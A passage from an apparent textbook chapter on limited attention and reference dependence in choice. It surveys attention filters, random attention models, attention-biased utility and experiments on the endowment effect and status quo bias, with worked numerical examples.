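### Inferring attention from choices

Any choice is consistent with any preferences if the observer can suppose that the person overlooked everything she did not choose. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) showed in *Revealed Attention* that one modest assumption lets the observer infer a good deal about preferences. Let Γ(*S*) be the set of options a person considers when she faces menu *S*. The assumption is that removing an option she does not consider from *S* leaves Γ(*S*) unchanged. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay called a rule with this property an attention filter.

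The assumption holds for someone who doesn't know an option exists, since she can't react when it disappears. It also holds for someone who decides which options are worth inspecting. If she left *x* out when it was available, she has no reason to revise her list when it is removed. Many shortcuts also satisfy it, such as reading only the first page of search results or comparing only the three cheapest suppliers.

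Suppose a person picks *x* from a menu, but picks something else once *y* is removed. Her consideration set must have changed, so it must have included *y*. She noticed *y* and still picked *x*, so she prefers *x* to *y*. On this view, the change in her choice reveals both what she noticed and what she likes, although standard theory treats it as irrational.

An observer can infer the saver's whole ranking of the funds, and which fund she overlooked, from two choices. She keeps fund *r* when the menu is *r*, *x* and *y*, and moves to *x* when *y* is removed. The observer can conclude that she noticed *y* and ranks *r* above it. If he also assumes that she always notices her own fund, her move shows that she ranks *x* above *r*. She must therefore have overlooked *x* when all three funds were available.

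An observer who ignores attention can infer the opposite of a person's true preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles that hold two products each, and a customer who visits only the first aisle. She ranks the four products *t*, *x*, *z*, *y* from best to worst. The supermarket puts *y* and *z* in the first aisle whenever it has them. It cannot fit *x* in the same aisle as *y*, because both come in big boxes, and it puts *t* in the first aisle only if there is room left.

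| Products in stock | Products in the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *z*, *t* | *y*, *z* | *z* |
| *x*, *z*, *t* | *x*, *z* | *x* |
| *x*, *t* | *x*, *t* | *t* |

This customer never buys *x* when the shop has *y*, and she buys *y* when the shop has only those two. Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 that these choices are enough to call *y* better for her than *x*. The attention filter implies the opposite. Removing *y* changed her choice from *z* to *x*, so she prefers *z* to *y*. Removing *z* changed her choice from *x* to *t*, so she prefers *x* to *z*, and therefore *x* to *y*.

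The method often recovers only part of a ranking. Suppose someone picks *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}, *x* from {*x*, *y*}, *y* from {*y*, *z*} and *z* from {*x*, *z*}. Removing *y* from the full menu changes her choice, so she prefers *x* to *y*. But *z* could be her favourite, which she overlooked in {*x*, *y*, *z*} and {*y*, *z*}, or her least favourite, which she chose from {*x*, *z*} because she overlooked *x*.

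If a person's choices always satisfy menu consistency, the method recovers nothing, because she may have compared every option or seen only the one she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as eye-tracking, or making a stronger assumption. For example, assuming that a person always considers at least two options, her choices from pairs reveal her entire ranking.

The theory is also testable, because no attention filter fits the choices if the inferred preferences form a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Masatlioglu and colleagues proved that if there is no such cycle, the choices fit the theory.

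### A reference option that everyone notices

Their theory contains no reference point. The simplest way to add one is to assume that a person always notices her reference option, while her attention to everything else stays the same. Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, set out this model as a special case of a fuller one that also limits what a person is willing to switch to. If *A*(*S*) is the set of options she would notice with no reference point, then

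*c*(*S*, *r*) = the best option in *A*(*S*) together with *r*.

They assume that if a person notices an option on a large menu, she also notices it on any smaller menu that includes it, because options compete for her attention and a smaller menu has fewer of them. This differs from the assumption behind the attention filter. They cite a 1984 study by Hoyer, in which 72 percent of shoppers buying laundry detergent looked at only one package, as evidence that people may look at very few options when they buy something regularly and already have a usual choice.

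The model allows choice overload, the tendency to keep the reference option *r* more often as the menu grows. A saver may notice a better fund on a list of three but miss it on a list of thirty. The model rules out the reverse. If she leaves *r* for *x* on the long list, she noticed *x*, so she would also notice it and leave *r* on any shorter version of the list that still includes *x*.

In this model, adding the reference option *r* to what a person notices either makes her choose *r* or changes nothing. The reference option therefore can't make her switch from one other option to another. Dean and colleagues give the example of someone with three possible jobs, who would take *y* if she had no current job. If she already works at *z*, she may prefer *x*, because *x* is better than *z* in every respect while *y* is in a worse location than *z*. The model rules out this switch from *y* to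 *x*, even though it is easy to understand.

In this model, too, a default can only help the person who has one, because it adds to the options she notices and removes none. If she picks *x* without a default and *r* with one, she must rank *r* above *x*. This model does not cover a saver who would read the whole list and pick *x* if she had no fund, but stops reading early because she has one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire results are also hard to explain this way. They estimate that making an option the status quo can raise its share from 9 to about 25 percent. On the simple model, the additional 16 percent would have to prefer that option to any other they noticed, yet overlook it when it was not the status quo, even though the question was short and listed only four options.

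### A reference option that directs attention

Kovach and Suleymanov let the reference point change a person's attention to the other options as well. They also let attention vary at random from one occasion to the next. Write *μ*ᵣ(*D*, *S*) for the probability that someone with reference point *r* and menu *S* considers exactly the set *D*, where *D* always contains *r*. The probability that she chooses *x* is then

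*p*ᵣ(*x*, *S*) = Σ *μ*ᵣ(*D*, *S*),

where the sum runs over every set *D* that lies inside *S*, contains *r* and has *x* as its best option. The ranking that decides which option is best is the same for every *r*. They also assume that every set containing *r* has some chance, however small, of being the one she considers.

They illustrate the idea with a traveller choosing a meal upgrade. If her default is a vegetarian meal, she tends to think of vegetarian dishes, and if it is a meat meal, she tends to think of meat. Suppose she ranks a beef fillet above a mushroom risotto, and both above the two standard meals. With the vegetarian default, she notices the beef with probability 0.3 and the risotto with probability 0.8. With the meat default, these probabilities are swapped. In both cases, she notices each upgrade independently of the other.

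| Upgrades she notices | Vegetarian default | Meat default | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | the beef |
| beef only | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | the beef |
| risotto only | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | the risotto |
| neither | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | a standard meal |

With the vegetarian default, she takes the beef on 30 percent of flights, the risotto on 56 percent and a standard meal on 14 percent. With the meat default, she takes the beef on 80 percent, the risotto on 6 percent and a standard meal on 14 percent. Her most frequent choice changes from risotto to beef, although her tastes stay the same and neither dish is the default. Loss aversion can also produce such reversals, so a reversal alone does not show that attention caused it.

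An airline that looked only at flights with the vegetarian default would conclude that she prefers risotto. It could learn her actual preference by making the upgrades the default. When the risotto is her default, she will sometimes notice the beef and take it, but when the beef is her default, she will never switch to the risotto, because she always notices the beef and likes it more.

Kovach and Suleymanov generalise this test in three axioms, which they explain with a job seeker whose current job is her reference point.

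- If she sometimes leaves Michigan for New York and sometimes leaves New York for California, she never leaves California for Michigan.
- If she never leaves California for New York, she sometimes leaves New York for California.
- Wherever she works now, she sometimes stays.

They proved that a person's choices fit the model if and only if they satisfy these axioms, and that only one preference ranking then fits those choices. She always notices her current job, so leaving it for another even once shows that she prefers the other. And since she has some chance of considering any given set of options, she will eventually leave a worse job for a better one. To rank two options, an observer therefore needs to know only which one she sometimes gives up for the other, however rarely.

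The second axiom excludes people who would never switch between two options, whichever one they started with. It therefore excludes the loss-averse student of the previous section, who keeps whichever of the mug and the chocolate she receives. Kovach and Suleymanov acknowledge this drawback. If they drop the requirement that every consideration set has some chance of occurring, only the first axiom remains. The model can then describe the student as someone who never notices the other item, but her choices no longer reveal which item she prefers.

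As a group, Knetsch's students violate the first axiom. Eleven percent of those who began with a mug swapped it for chocolate, and 10 percent of those who began with chocolate swapped it for a mug. If they all had the same tastes, one of those figures should have been zero. The model can describe a group only if its members share a ranking and differ in what they notice. Kovach and Suleymanov point out that letting tastes vary as well would leave the theory with few restrictions, unless researchers also made assumptions about how the mix of tastes changes with the reference point.

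### A default that hurts its own chances

A person always notices her reference option, which makes her more likely to choose it. But the reference option may also draw her attention to something better. If the risotto is the traveller's default, she may think of expensive dishes and notice the beef with probability 0.6. She then chooses the risotto on 40 percent of flights, compared with 56 percent when the default was the standard vegetarian meal.

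Loss aversion cannot produce this result. In the 1991 model with λ above 1, moving from *z* to *x* by way of *y* never feels better than moving there directly, because the detour can add losses. This means *V*(*x* | *z*) is at least *V*(*y* | *z*) + *V*(*x* | *y*). If someone starting from *z* chooses *y* over *x*, then *V*(*y* | *z*) is at least *V*(*x* | *z*), so *V*(*x* | *y*) cannot be positive and she has no reason to switch to *x* once she has *y*. An experiment in which people chose an option less often because it was the default would therefore count strongly against loss aversion as the whole explanation.

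### Why a longer menu can favour the default

The general model puts no limits on how attention changes from one menu to another. Kovach and Suleymanov also studied three narrower versions, which they adapted from earlier models without reference points.

The traveller's attention is independent, meaning that each option has its own chance of being noticed, that chance is the same on every menu, and noticing one option does not affect the chance of noticing another.

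With constant attention, a person behaves as if she drew a list of options at random before seeing the menu and then considered whatever on the list was available. She may be more likely to notice one vegetarian dish when she notices another, but her chance of noticing any particular dish is the same on every menu that includes it.

With Luce attention, which resembles a rule for choice probabilities that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, every possible consideration set has a fixed weight *π*ᵣ(*D*). The chance that she considers *D* is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets the menu makes possible:

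*μ*ᵣ(*D*, *S*) = *π*ᵣ(*D*) / Σ *π*ᵣ(*D*′).

Independent attention is the special case that satisfies both of the other descriptions.

Choice overload, where adding options makes a person more likely to keep *r*, cannot occur under independent or constant attention. In both versions, she keeps *r* only when she notices nothing better, and adding options does not change her chance of noticing the better options already on the menu. She may also notice a new option that is better than *r*, so the probability that she keeps *r* falls or stays the same.

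Under Luce attention, new options bring new consideration sets that compete with the old ones. Take the saver whose funds *r*, *x* and *y* are worth 6, 8 and 4 to her, and give her possible consideration sets these weights:

| She considers | Weight | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| *r* only | 1 | *r* |
| *r* and *x* | 3 | *x* |
| *r* and *y* | 5 | *r* |
| all three | 1 | *x* |

If the menu contains only *r* and *x*, the total weight is 4 and she keeps *r* with probability 1/4. Adding *y* raises the total to 10, and the sets that lead her to keep *r* have a weight of 6, so she keeps it with probability 0.6. She never picks *y*, which is worse than the fund she has, but it takes up attention that would have gone to *x*. If she noticed each fund independently, with the same 3/4 chance of noticing *x*, she would keep *r* with probability 1/4 on either menu.

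Even Luce attention permits overload only when the menu gains options the person ranks below *r*. Adding an option she ranks above *r* creates no new set in which *r* is best. The total weight rises but the weight of the sets in which *r* is best does not, so she keeps *r* less often. If people kept a default more often after the menu gained only options they preferred to it, Luce attention would be wrong, and of these models only the general one would still fit.

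### When nobody can see the reference option

A pension provider knows which fund a saver holds, but a shop may not know what its customers compare its goods with. Someone buying a television may have in mind one she admired at a neighbour's house, and someone else may be thinking of past purchases that the shop has no record of. *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* presents a model for such cases, in which a reference option is any option that a person always notices. She may have several or none, and they stay the same from menu to menu. She buys nothing only when she notices nothing on the menu.

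An observer can find a person's reference options by offering her each option on its own. The options she always takes are the ones she always notices, because she leaves with nothing only when she misses the option. This method needs much less data than Kovach and Suleymanov's test, which requires seeing the same person choose from each menu with each option as her reference point.

In exchange he learns less about her tastes. He can tell from her choices how she ranks every option against each reference option, but he may not be able to tell how she ranks two other options against each other. Suppose she always notices *a*, and from a menu of *a*, *b* and *c* she takes *b* half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. She may like *b* best and be equally likely to consider *a* alone, *a* with *b*, *a* with *c*, or all three. Or she may like *c* best but notice it only a quarter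 of the time, and notice *b* but not *c* half the time.

If we also assume that the chooser notices each option independently of the others, an observer can recover the reference options, her full ranking and the chance that she notices each option. If she prefers *b* to *c*, withdrawing *b* makes her take *c* more often, because she sometimes took *b* when she had noticed both, while withdrawing *c* doesn't change how often she takes *b*.

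### How little the general model rules out

The general model's weakness is that it fits almost anything. Kovach and Suleymanov's three axioms concern only what a person sometimes or never does, not how often she does it. Suppose she ranks *x* above *y* and both above *r*, her reference point. She could choose *x* 1 percent of the time and *y* 98 percent, then *x* 98 percent and *y* 1 percent once the menu gains an option she never chooses. The model would still fit, because the longer menu could have made her notice *x* almost every time.

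Kovach and Suleymanov proved that the model fits every possible pattern of choice if researchers can't see the reference point, it can vary freely with the menu, and some consideration sets can have zero probability. Random attention with no reference point also fits every pattern if some consideration sets can have zero probability. An observer can explain the share of people who choose each option by supposing that those people considered nothing else.

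Researchers can avoid this by restricting attention, as Luce attention and the attention filter do, but they then have to defend the restriction. A good fit also doesn't show that attention affected the choices. Kovach and Suleymanov show that the choices of anyone with constant attention could also come from someone who notices everything and whose tastes vary at random, in a way that depends on the reference point. Their construction replaces each consideration set with a ranking that puts the members of that set at the top. For the traveller with the vegetarian default, this means that she sees every dish and ranks the risotto above the beef on 56 percent of flights. Her choices are the same as if she had failed to notice the beef on those flights.

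A consideration set could likewise be the set of options that a person is willing to switch to from *r*, whether or not she has noticed the rest. We then cannot tell from choices that fit constant attention whether the reference point changes what she values or what she notices. Choice overload under Luce attention is more informative, because if people notice everything and their tastes do not depend on the menu, a longer menu cannot make any existing option more popular, however much tastes vary from person to person.

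### Measuring attention

The other way to separate attention from taste is to measure what people look at. Geng (2016), in *Decision Time, Consideration Time, and Status Quo Bias*, ran experiments in which the options were fixed sums of money, each written as an arithmetic expression that participants had to work out. Participants spent more time on the default than on the alternatives. They failed to choose an alternative that was better than the default 28 percent of the time, but wrongly chose a worse one only 11 percent of the time. Dean and colleagues report that Geng used Mouselab, software that tracks which pieces of information people open on a screen, and that participants were also more likely to look at the default.

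Loss aversion cannot easily explain the missed opportunities, because sums of money lie on a single dimension and exchanging the default for a larger sum is purely a gain. Participants also had no time to become attached to the default, which was only an arithmetic expression. Geng also found evidence that the unequal attention caused the unequal errors, which helps rule out the possibility that people looked longer at the default because they had already decided to keep it.

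The errors do not quite match the models, though. Someone who always considers the default and takes the best option she considers never ends up with anything worse than the default, yet people in these experiments did so 11 percent of the time. They must have got some of the sums wrong, and some of those who passed up a better alternative had probably looked at it and made the same kind of mistake. Consideration sets treat an option as either considered or not, whereas Geng measured attention by time spent, and a person who glances at an option may know its value only roughly.

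Because of the arithmetic, the options also took effort to evaluate, as pension funds do but coffee mugs don't. These experiments are therefore more relevant to retirement plans than to Knetsch's classroom experiment.

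## The view that reference points change which attributes are weighed

On this view, the reference point draws a person's attention to particular attributes, or features, of the options, and an attribute that gets more attention counts for more in the choice. This can happen even when the person notices every option. Knetsch's students could hardly have overlooked the mug or the chocolate bar, but a student with a mug may have thought mostly about coffee, and one with a bar mostly about chocolate.

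Bhatia and Golman (2018), in *Attention and Reference Dependence*, turned this idea into a model. They start from priming, the finding that a word or picture makes related ideas easier to think of. Someone who has just read "dog" thinks more readily of things to do with dogs, and of cats, which share many of a dog's features. Bhatia and Golman suggest that an owned object likewise makes its own strongest attributes easier to think of. Ownership has no special role in their theory, where a reference point is an option that stands out from the others.

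### Weights that depend on what a person has

As in the 1991 model of loss aversion, a person splits each option into attributes. Let *V*ₖ(*x*ₖ) be the worth to her of the amount of attribute *k* in option *x*, which does not depend on her reference point. Let *α*ₖ(*r*ₖ) be the weight she gives that attribute, which rises with the amount of it in her reference option *r*. Her attention-biased utility is

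*U*(*x* | *r*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ(*r*ₖ) · [*V*ₖ(*x*ₖ) − *V*ₖ(*r*ₖ)].

Subtracting *V*ₖ(*r*ₖ) sets the value of staying at the reference point to zero and does not change which option is best. Within an attribute, gains and losses carry the same weight.

Take the student who values a mug at 1 and a chocolate bar at 1.2, and treat each object as one attribute. Suppose she gives an attribute a weight of 1.5 if her reference option has it and 1 if it doesn't.

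| She starts with | Weights on mug and chocolate | Value of ending with the mug | Value of ending with the chocolate | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.2 | the chocolate |
| the mug | 1.5 and 1 | 0 | (1 × 1.2) − (1.5 × 1) = −0.3 | the mug |
| the chocolate | 1 and 1.5 | (1 × 1) − (1.5 × 1.2) = −0.8 | 0 | the chocolate |

This is an endowment effect, and the model produces it without built-in loss aversion. Losing a mug lowers its owner's utility by 1.5, while gaining one raises a non-owner's utility by only 1, because the owner is thinking more about mugs. Bhatia and Golman prove that when one option is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on some, moving from the better option to the worse one always changes utility by more than moving the other way.

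The same weights produce a gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Buyers and sellers start with the same money, so they give money the same weight, say 1. An owner then asks 1.5 times what the mug is worth to her, while buyers and choosers name exactly what it is worth to them. This roughly fits the prices Kahneman and colleagues recorded, although matching their sellers' prices would take a weight of about 2.3 instead of 1.5.

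### Attention as the cause, utility as the result

In the table, an owner swaps only if the other item is worth more than 1.5 times her own. A loss-averse owner with a λ of 1.5 would follow the same rule. Carmon and Ariely (2000), whose experiments in *Focusing on the Forgone* helped to inspire the model, had already acknowledged that a mathematical version of their attention account would look no different from loss aversion.

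The model therefore makes the two channels hard to tell apart, because attention produces a utility function that depends on the reference point. As in the 1991 model, a person with a fixed reference point always satisfies menu consistency, so she never shows choice overload. A test that withdraws an unwanted fund would therefore classify her with the loss-averse saver, even though attention explains her behaviour.

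As with the two savers, the cause still matters for judging whether a mug owner has chosen well. If she is merely thinking too little about chocolate, a reminder could make her swap, and *V* is arguably a better measure than *U* of what is good for her. Bhatia and Golman give a numerical example in which the two measures differ. Suppose the options are three flats, scored for space and light, and the weight on each attribute equals the score of the flat where the person now lives. The last three columns show the weighted scores, without the constant.

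| Flat | Space | Light | Plain total | Seen from A | Seen from B | Seen from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 52 | 54 | 52 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 58 | 59 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 9 | 52 | 59 | 65 |

Someone living in A moves to B. Living there makes her care more about space, so she moves on to C and stays. Each move looked like an improvement when she made it, but she ends up in the flat with the lowest total. Bhatia and Golman prove that, for desirable goods, such a chain of moves always ends, so nobody can profit by taking her through the same cycle of moves repeatedly. They point out that some models based on prospect theory allow such cycles.

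The flats example also distinguishes the model from simple loss aversion. A person who starts in A chooses B, but a person who starts in B leaves it, so B does worse when it is the default. Loss aversion with a constant λ above 1 rules this out.

Varying the number of items in the reference point also tests the view. Suppose the weight on mugs is 1 plus 0.5 for each mug in the reference point, and a person must choose between one mug and one pen. Her weight on mugs is 2 if she had expected two mugs and 2.5 if she had expected three, so she is more likely to take the mug if she had expected three. Prospect theory predicts the opposite if each further loss hurts less than the one before, because a person already two mugs short minds losing another less than a person one mug short does. Bhatia and Golman cite a 2013 study by Schurr and Ritov, which found no endowment effect when people gave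 up only part of what they owned. Bhatia and Golman count this in their favour, although strictly their model predicts a smaller effect in that case, not its absence.

A weakness of the model is that it leaves researchers free to choose the attention weights. Bhatia and Golman suggest measuring attention separately, or assuming that all attributes follow the same rule. They also concede that the theory would be practically impossible to refute if researchers could invent mental attributes to suit the data. The attribute for a mug can simply be "mug", but it is less clear which attributes owning a pension fund should draw attention to.

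### Salience and too many attributes

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed a different rule for attention in 2012. In their salience theory, the weight on an attribute depends on how much the options differ on it, so people overweight whatever stands out. In this account, an owner first briefly considers her mug on its own, which makes its good features stand out. Bhatia and Golman object that the endowment effect then depends on owners sometimes forgetting the other options when they value what they have. They add that the theory does not explain Herne's 1998 finding that reference points strong on one attribute and weak on another influenced choices more than balanced ones.

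Attention to attributes can also favour a default even when the default doesn't affect which attributes a person notices. In one of two models by Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, each attribute has its own chance of being noticed. An option does well when a person notices the attributes on which it ranks first and misses the others. If no option wins, she falls back on the default.

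Suppose there are three products. The first ranks highest on screen size, which she notices with probability 0.6, and the second ranks highest on battery life, which she notices with probability 0.9. She picks the first product with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.03, where dividing by 2 splits the chance of missing battery life between the two products that do not lead on it. She picks the second with probability 0.18 and the third with probability 0.01. She keeps the default with probability 0.78, mostly because she often notices both attributes and a different product ranks highest on each.

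When there are many attributes, a product that ranks first on all of them can still lose most of the time. If there are ten attributes and each is noticed with probability 0.9, the product wins only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Similarly, a new employee may give up on a long comparison of funds and keep the one she has. But if there is only one attribute and at least two alternatives, the rule never selects the default, whereas Geng's participants often kept a default sum of money when a larger one was available.

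The default's share depends greatly on how attention adds up. In the second model by Basu Mallik and colleagues, the person averages over attributes and gives each product credit for its full rank. With the same products and attention, this share falls from 78 to 25 percent.

### What buyers and sellers dwell on

Choices between mugs and chocolate bars cannot separate attribute weighting from loss aversion, so psychologists have tried to observe what people think about and look at. Carmon and Ariely proposed that people concentrate on what they would give up, so a seller thinks about the object and a buyer about the money.

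In a telephone survey of 93 Duke University students who had entered a lottery for the right to buy tickets to the final stage of the national college basketball championship, the median student would have paid $150 for a ticket but would have wanted $1,500 to sell one. The two prices were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Students also estimated what it would cost to buy something else that would give them as much pleasure. These estimates were correlated with their selling prices (0.55) but hardly with their buying prices (0.07). Selling prices were higher among students who had watched more games on television and among those who thought the event more important. Buying prices were instead related to how much a student would pay for a flight to the game.

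Those prices were hypothetical, and limited budgets could explain much of the pattern. A student with $150 to spend offers about $150 however much he loves basketball. Carmon and Ariely did not control for budgets, but argued that budgets could not easily explain the results of their later studies. In one, 75 students gave both buying and selling prices for nine tickets. The importance of the game and the expected heat in the stadium affected selling prices more, while the printed price and a rebate affected buying prices more. In the telephone survey, students who owned a ticket gave much the same prices as those who imagined owning one, so taking a seller's point of view seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

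Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan set out in 2007, holds that people value an object by asking themselves a series of questions, beginning with the reasons for leaving things as they are. An owner first thinks of reasons to keep the object, and a non-owner of reasons to keep the money. These first answers count for more and make later ones harder to recall. Johnson and colleagues found that owners and non-owners did think of their reasons in different orders, and that the order could account for the gap between their prices. Nayakankuppam and Mishra found in 2005 that sellers had a better grasp of an object's good features than buyers did, and a worse grasp of its bad ones.

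These studies relied on people's memories and reports, but Ashby, Dickert and Glöckner (2012), in *Focusing on what you own*, recorded eye movements. They asked 53 people to price 80 lottery tickets, with real payments. Each ticket had a high prize of at least €5 and a low one of €0.50 or less, and both stayed on the screen with their probabilities. Buyers spent 44 percent of their looking time on the low prize, compared with 37 percent for sellers. A ticket's price fell by about €0.67 for every extra 10 percentage points of time on the low prize, and looks in the first half of a trial affected the price about three times as strongly as looks in the second half. That fits query theory's claim that early thoughts count for more. The data did not support another of its claims, that people later turn to the opposite kind of information.

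Differences in gaze accounted for about 17 percent of the gap between buyers and sellers. That share could be too low, because where people look is only a rough guide to what they think about, or too high, because people look longer at what they already like.

The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was also larger after 15 seconds than after 5 in the eye-tracking study. An earlier experiment with hypothetical prices found the same pattern. In it, 84 people priced lotteries as both buyers and sellers, two weeks apart, in either order. This counts against the theory that sellers start high, buyers start low and both work towards the middle, because more time should then narrow the gap. It fits the idea that each group keeps collecting one-sided evidence. But there was already a gap at 5 seconds, so different starting prices may have played some part.

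In *Constructing preference from experience*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2012) let participants learn what a lottery paid by drawing from it as many times as they wanted before naming a price. Sellers tended to stop after a high payment and buyers after a low one, so they saw different samples of the same lottery. The more these samples differed, the larger the gap between selling and buying prices. Sellers and buyers may therefore name different prices because they have seen different evidence, even if they weigh it in the same way.

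In all these experiments, a reluctance to trade might be confused with a difference in value. In *The art of the deal*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by using how long each decision took as well as the choice made. They tracked the eyes of 64 people who each considered 100 offers as a buyer and 100 as a seller. A ticket with a face value of ¥16 paid a random amount between nothing and ¥16, so it was worth ¥8 on average. Participants bought 40 percent of the time and sold 47 percent. If they had valued the tickets consistently, the two shares would have added up to about 100 percent.

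Sheng and colleagues fitted a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of two decisions. In this model, ownership can give the ticket more weight or start the person closer to the threshold for doing nothing. Heavier weighting mostly changes how fast evidence builds up, while a closer start mostly affects quick decisions, so response times help to distinguish them. Fitting the data required both effects. The researchers estimated that sellers gave the ticket about 1.24 times the weight that buyers did, and that buyers started slightly closer to not buying and sellers slightly closer to not selling.

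Gaze was related to the first of these biases, since people with a larger difference in weights also divided their looks differently between the ticket and the price. On average, however, the difference in gaze between sellers and buyers was small and just short of statistical significance, with sellers spending 51.8 percent of their looking time on the ticket and buyers 49.9 percent. The head start was related to pupil size instead. Pupils widen with effort and arousal, and they widened when people overcame their bias toward the status quo to make a deal. Part of the endowment effect in this experiment therefore looks like inertia rather than a difference in attribute weights.

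### Changing what people attend to

Randomly assigning people to be buyers or sellers and then recording their gaze does not show that gaze changed their prices. Loss aversion could cause the attention, since someone who dreads losing a mug will think about the mug. Willemsen, Böckenholt and Johnson, in *Choice by value encoding and value construction*, found evidence for this sequence in records of how people searched for information. People first registered losses as losses, which led to lopsided comparisons that distorted how they valued the attributes.

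Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed attention directly. Carmon and Ariely approached 250 students queuing for tickets to a major basketball game. Before asking for prices, they had some students rate the importance of statements about the uses of money, and others rate statements about the pleasures of basketball. If sellers already think about the game, and buyers about the money, each group should respond mainly to what it would otherwise neglect. Thinking about money changed selling prices but had no significant effect on buying prices, while thinking about basketball changed buying prices but had no significant effect on selling prices. The effect on sellers was strong, but the effect on buyers was weak and not significant at the usual level on a two-sided test.

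Johnson, Häubl and Keinan had owners consider reasons for giving an object up before reasons for keeping it, and had non-owners reverse their usual order too. The difference between the two groups' prices was then no longer significant. Loss aversion does not predict this, because both groups still considered the same two questions and owners would still have had to give up the object.

Other experiments drew attention to an object without giving it to anyone. Bhatia and Golman cite Dhar and Simonson (1992), who found that more people chose a desirable item when it was made more prominent, and Bushong and colleagues (2010), who found that people would pay more for an item that was physically in front of them. These results support the idea that an object only has to stand out to serve as a reference point.

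The experiments show that attention can create or remove a difference in value, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the ordinary endowment effect it causes. Asking a seller to list the uses of money redirects her thoughts, but it may also remind her of a bill she had forgotten or suggest what the experimenter expects. A gap that is no longer statistically significant may also still exist. At most, one can infer that a seller's high price depends partly on what comes to mind, and that a few questions can alter the pain of loss.

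### Things nobody wants

Undesirable items provide the clearest test, because this view and the 1991 model make opposite predictions about them. Suppose a driver must either pay a speeding fine or attend traffic school, and she dislikes the two equally, so that *V* is −1 for each. If the fine is her reference point, she gives it a weight of 1.5 and traffic school a weight of 1. Switching to traffic school is then worth (1 × −1) − (1.5 × −1) = 0.5, so she switches. If she had started with traffic school, she would have switched to the fine. In the 1991 model with a λ of 2, getting rid of the fine is a gain of 1 and taking on the class is a loss of 2, so she keeps whichever she starts with.

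Brenner, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2007), in *On the Psychology of Loss Aversion*, gave people this choice, among others, and found that they preferred to switch. Attention-biased utility predicts this reversed endowment effect, but Brenner and colleagues explained it by distinguishing two kinds of loss aversion. One is a greater sensitivity to bad changes than to good ones, and the other is a greater sensitivity to things leaving one's possession than to things entering it. If whatever leaves one's possession counts 1.5 times as much as what enters it, the driver's sum is the same as the one above. The reversal is therefore evidence against the usual kind of loss aversion, but it cannot show whether people switch because of attention or because of a special feeling about parting with things.

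Bhatia and Golman see a sign of the same effect in the labour market, where workers are more likely to leave dangerous jobs even though those jobs pay a premium. But the premium may be too small, or workers may learn how bad the job is only after they start.

In *Exchange asymmetries for bads?*, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köhler (2016) found that the laboratory result depended on whether the choice was real. People choosing between tedious tasks, such as sorting confetti, tended to swap their assigned task when the choice was hypothetical but to keep it when they really had to do the task. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köhler suggested that people think first about what they have, as in salience theory, and stop there if nothing is at stake. When the consequences are real, people go on to compare the options, and loss aversion then affects their choice.

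Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2018), in *Reversing the endowment effect*, tested this by making comparison difficult. They gave 200 people recruited online a gamble with either a 40 percent chance of 30 cents or an 80 percent chance of 15 cents. Half stood to win the money, and half stood to lose it from their pay. Some could see the other gamble before deciding whether to swap, and the rest saw only a question mark. When the alternative was hidden, the odds of keeping the gamble were 2.9 times as high for wins as for losses. When it was visible, there was no significant difference. A second experiment with 200 people, about a tedious clicking task, gave the same pattern.

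Hiding the alternative prevented comparison, but it also gave people who drew a losing gamble a sensible reason to switch. They knew that gambles could add to their pay or reduce it, so they could hope for something better behind the question mark. To avoid this problem, Pryor and colleagues showed another group both gambles but gave them only ten seconds to decide. The odds of keeping a gamble again differed between wins and losses, and were about three times as high for wins.

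Attention-biased utility does not predict these limits. A person who can see both gambles and take her time still has a reference point, so its bad features should still weigh more heavily and push her to swap. The model could account for the limits if comparing options evens out attention. But comparison should then also weaken the ordinary endowment effect for desirable things, and in Ashby and colleagues' experiments more time made that effect stronger.

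Pryor and colleagues also proposed an explanation that does not require people to pay special attention to what they own. Someone who has just received something bad may still be comparing it with how things stood a moment ago, and want to be rid of it because it falls short of that older reference point. In another experiment, with 200 people, they used a practice gamble to set expectations. People tended to swap the gamble they then received if the practice gamble had been better, and to keep it if the practice gamble had been worse, whether the gamble they received was good or bad. A model with ordinary loss aversion and a reference point that updates slowly could fit all of these results, although Pryor and colleagues do not claim that it is the best explanation.

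The reversal itself is also unreliable. *Ownership Polarization*, a doctoral dissertation, reports a series of studies of undesirable items. Ownership reversed the effect in the first three studies but had no significant effect in the next two or in an attempted replication. In three others, the results went in the direction expected if people think better of a thing because it is theirs. The dissertation concludes that an as yet unidentified condition determines whether the reversal appears.

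## Models that combine constraints on choice with limited attention

A reference point can affect choice by splitting the menu into options a person is willing to switch to and options she rules out, without changing what any option is worth or how much any feature counts. Masatlioglu and Ok proposed a theory of this kind in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) and generalised it in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013).

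In the general version, a person has a single utility function, *U*, that never changes. Each reference point *r* has a constraint set *Q*(*r*), which contains *r* and the options she is willing to take in its place. Without a reference point she takes the best option on the menu. With one,

*c*(*S*, *r*) = the best option, according to *U*, that lies in both *S* and *Q*(*r*).

If *Q*(*r*) always contains every alternative, she has no status quo bias, and if it only ever contains *r*, she always keeps *r*.

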